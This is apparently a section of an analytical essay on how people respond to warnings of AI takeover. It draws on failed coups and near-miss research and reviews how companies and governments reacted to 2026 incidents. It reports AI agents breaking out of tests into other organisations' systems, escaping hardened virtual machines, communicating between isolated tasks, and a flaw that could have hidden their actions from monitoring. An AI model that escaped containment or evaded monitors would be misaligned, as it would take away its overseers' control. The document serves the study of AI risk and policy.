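After a failed coup, as after a failed AI takeover attempt, the survivors have to decide what to do about those who might try to seize power next. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 230 failed.

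A failed coup can be followed by a successful one, as happened in Chile in 1973. In June, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago, and loyal troops defeated it within hours. General Augusto Pinochet helped put down the revolt, became head of the army in August, and led the coup that overthrew the government in September. The first attempt led to the removal of some rash officers but left the more patient Pinochet in place, and it may have taught him and his allies how the government would defend itself.

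In February 1981, armed officers stormed Spain's parliament and held its members overnight, but the king ordered the army to stay loyal and the coup collapsed without a death. Courts jailed its leaders. The authorities uncovered another plot in 1982 before anyone could carry it out, and Spain has remained a democracy. In Turkey, where a failed coup in 2016 killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and then won a referendum that gave the president much more power. Turkey has had no further coup attempt, but the government's response weakened the checks on whoever governs.

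#### Do failed coups make later ones more likely?

Three cases are too few to show which outcome is typical. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that a coup made further coups more likely. But they studied successful coups, which put people in power who had just shown that force works. A failed attempt might instead discourage further attempts.

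Counting how often one failed coup follows another would also mislead, because failures happen mostly in countries where coups are already likely. Suppose ten unstable countries each have a 10% chance of a coup attempt in any year, and 90 stable ones each have a 0.5% chance. The average chance is 1.45%. If attempts are equally likely to fail in both groups, a country that has just had a failed attempt has about a 69% chance of being unstable, so its chance of another attempt next year is about 7%. That is nearly five times the average, even though the failure didn't change the country's risk. A useful study would have to compare countries that were equally prone to coups beforehand.

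Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson found in *Leader Survival and Purges After a Failed Coup d'État* (2018) that leaders who purged their opponents after a failed coup tended to stay in power longer. The AI equivalent would be to withdraw every model related to the one that rebelled. However, leaders strong enough to carry out a purge may have been safer to begin with, and their staying in office longer doesn't necessarily benefit the country.

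Coups also have features that a contest with AI might lack. Governments can jail plotters, who cannot leave copies of themselves behind. Later plotters come from the same army and have roughly the same abilities, whereas the next AI to attempt a takeover might be much more capable.

### Near misses

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor wasn't damaged, because it was running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged the company to warn other operators, but it hadn't done so by the time the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

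Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley offer an explanation for failures like this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives had survived such weather took more risks, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

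A narrow escape can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used stories about hurricanes. People were less inclined to protect themselves from the next storm if they were told only that an earlier one had done no harm, but more inclined to if they were told how close it had come to causing a disaster.

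Those decisions were hypothetical, but data from real companies fit the same pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses in which the danger wasn't obvious.

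For AI, this suggests that how investigators describe an escape could affect what people do about it. Readers may treat the incident as a success if a report says "the company contained the incident." They would see the danger more easily if the report described what the AI could have reached if one more control had failed. Such judgments are easier for airlines, which know what a crash looks like, whereas experts disagree about whether any AI incident so far came close to a catastrophe.

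### How did the companies respond to the incidents of 2026?

Nobody reported any deaths from the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. The responses therefore show how people react to warnings without reported deaths, not to a million deaths. Several responses had begun before the July breach of Hugging Face, so the incidents weren't the only cause.

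| Response | Did the incidents cause it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and new containment | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Training has resumed without internet access |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably in part | Work has begun at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements |
| White House accord | Probably in part | Voluntary, with target dates |
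| Federal Trade Commission investigation | It reportedly began earlier | The commission has issued subpoenas |
| California's and New York's safety laws | No, both date from 2025 | Binding statutes |
| Federal safety law | Some proposals are older | No agreement on its contents |
| US–China channel for reporting incidents | Unclear | Agreed in principle |

#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause has the clearest link to an incident. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23.

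OpenAI did change its practices in the meantime, barring its training systems from the internet and having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, simulated computers meant to confine them, and found new routes to the internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach had done. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

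Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

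Better containment makes it harder for a misaligned AI to succeed but doesn't change its goals, which was Carlsmith's first doubt about relying on warnings. It could also give false comfort if the agents testing the defences are less capable than the models the defences will later have to contain.

OpenAI has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. So many harmless incidents don't show that such incidents are safe, though people could easily take them that way. If each of 100 independent incidents had a 1% chance of killing someone, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them did.

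#### Slowing down

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There is little evidence yet about whether anyone has slowed down. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On benchmarks, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained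 much of the increase.

Most of the year in question came before Amodei's essay, and he had called on the whole industry to slow down, not promised that Anthropic would do so alone. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word, but later assessments can be compared with it. If Anthropic is still improving its models at this rate in late 2027, the essay will have made little difference to the company's pace.

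#### Letting evaluators in

The promise about evaluators has produced more visible results. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The September promise expanded an existing arrangement with METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the past year.

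Work on the study of Anthropic's pace began earlier in the year and was separate from the promise, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study is still a useful preview of what evaluators can tell the public. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the findings harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what is speeding up the work would help other developers go faster too.

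That is a trade-off, since a warning that helps competitors accelerate could do more harm than good. It also means outsiders have to trust the evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, although they give it access and free use of their models. It can say when redactions affect its conclusions, so a company can't quietly remove the evidence.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. Among other claims, it will examine whether OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use, which is much more directly relevant to takeover than most safety tests are. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

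In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it needs for a particular assessment, which is narrower than an employee's access. It also presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The criticism seems fair, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still widen the access. No law required either company to let evaluators in or prevents either from removing them.

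### How did governments respond?

#### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have a committee of independent directors enforce any repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

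The accord may be a lighter response than one the White House had chosen before the Hugging Face breach. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered a voluntary system in June for the government to examine advanced models before their release. The law firm sees September's emphasis on "self-policing" as a move in the other direction. If so, over a summer of alarming incidents, the White House went from proposing government checks to agreeing that companies would arrange their own.

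The commitments have since become more specific. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but the accord still has no penalty for missing them.

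#### Investigators and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Unlike the accord, the subpoenas are legal demands. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the commission wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material, and reportedly plans to question senior executives.

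The incidents probably strengthened the FTC's investigation, but they didn't start it. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Consumer protection law is also an awkward tool for preventing a takeover, because it suits cases in which a company misled or harmed its customers, and the most dangerous models may be ones that no customer has used. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, and the same limit may apply to their case.

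California and New York already had laws aimed more directly at catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Their governors signed them in 2025, so neither was a response to the 2026 incidents. The laws illustrate the value of having a policy ready, which is one of the eight criteria for an effective warning. California had passed a requirement to report serious safety incidents before the summer's breaches, while Congress was still debating one afterwards.

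#### Congress and the voters

Congress did not pass a safety law in the months after the Hugging Face breach. By mid-September, it had almost no chance left to act before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The incidents were a warning, but they happened in an election year, when legislators had little time left to respond.

The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their demand for electricity and water, so the poll doesn't show how many people voted because of rogue AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures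 to restrict data centres, which might slow AI development for reasons unrelated to its safety.

In a September poll cited in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Without results for the same question from before July, we can't tell how much the incidents changed public opinion.

Legislators have made many proposals. The most cautious would make companies report incidents, and others would require continuous independent evaluation or a working "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus about which ideas could become law or whether federal law should override state law. Some of this work predates the breach; Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier AI safety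 in June.

House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to quickly assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus could be useful after a failed takeover attempt, when officials would need to know within days whether an AI had acted on its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a plan to rework the FRONTIER Act, one of the main safety bills, so that it covers more incidents and adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

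Any such law would probably need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Trump opposes measures he thinks would slow the industry, so a binding federal law is possible but far from certain.

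#### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks about advanced AI, and the White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The agreement came two months after the Hugging Face breach, but the timing alone doesn't show that the breach caused it.

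US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The two presidents promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

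The alert channel resembles the convention on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl. Both are attractive because they restrict nobody's technology. The channel would do little to stop a company from building a rogue AI, but a working one could save many lives in a failed takeover attempt by helping each government learn that the AI, and not the other country, was behind an attack.

The United States did impose a binding restriction that month, but it applied to Chinese developers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let them rent restricted AI chips in data centres abroad. American controls on chip exports long predate the 2026 incidents, and a scandal over sales by the chipmaker Nvidia had added to the pressure for tighter ones. Even so, American companies were subject to voluntary commitments while their Chinese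 rivals faced a legal barrier. In the model of a race described earlier, governments would behave this way if each trusted its own country's AI more than its rival's.
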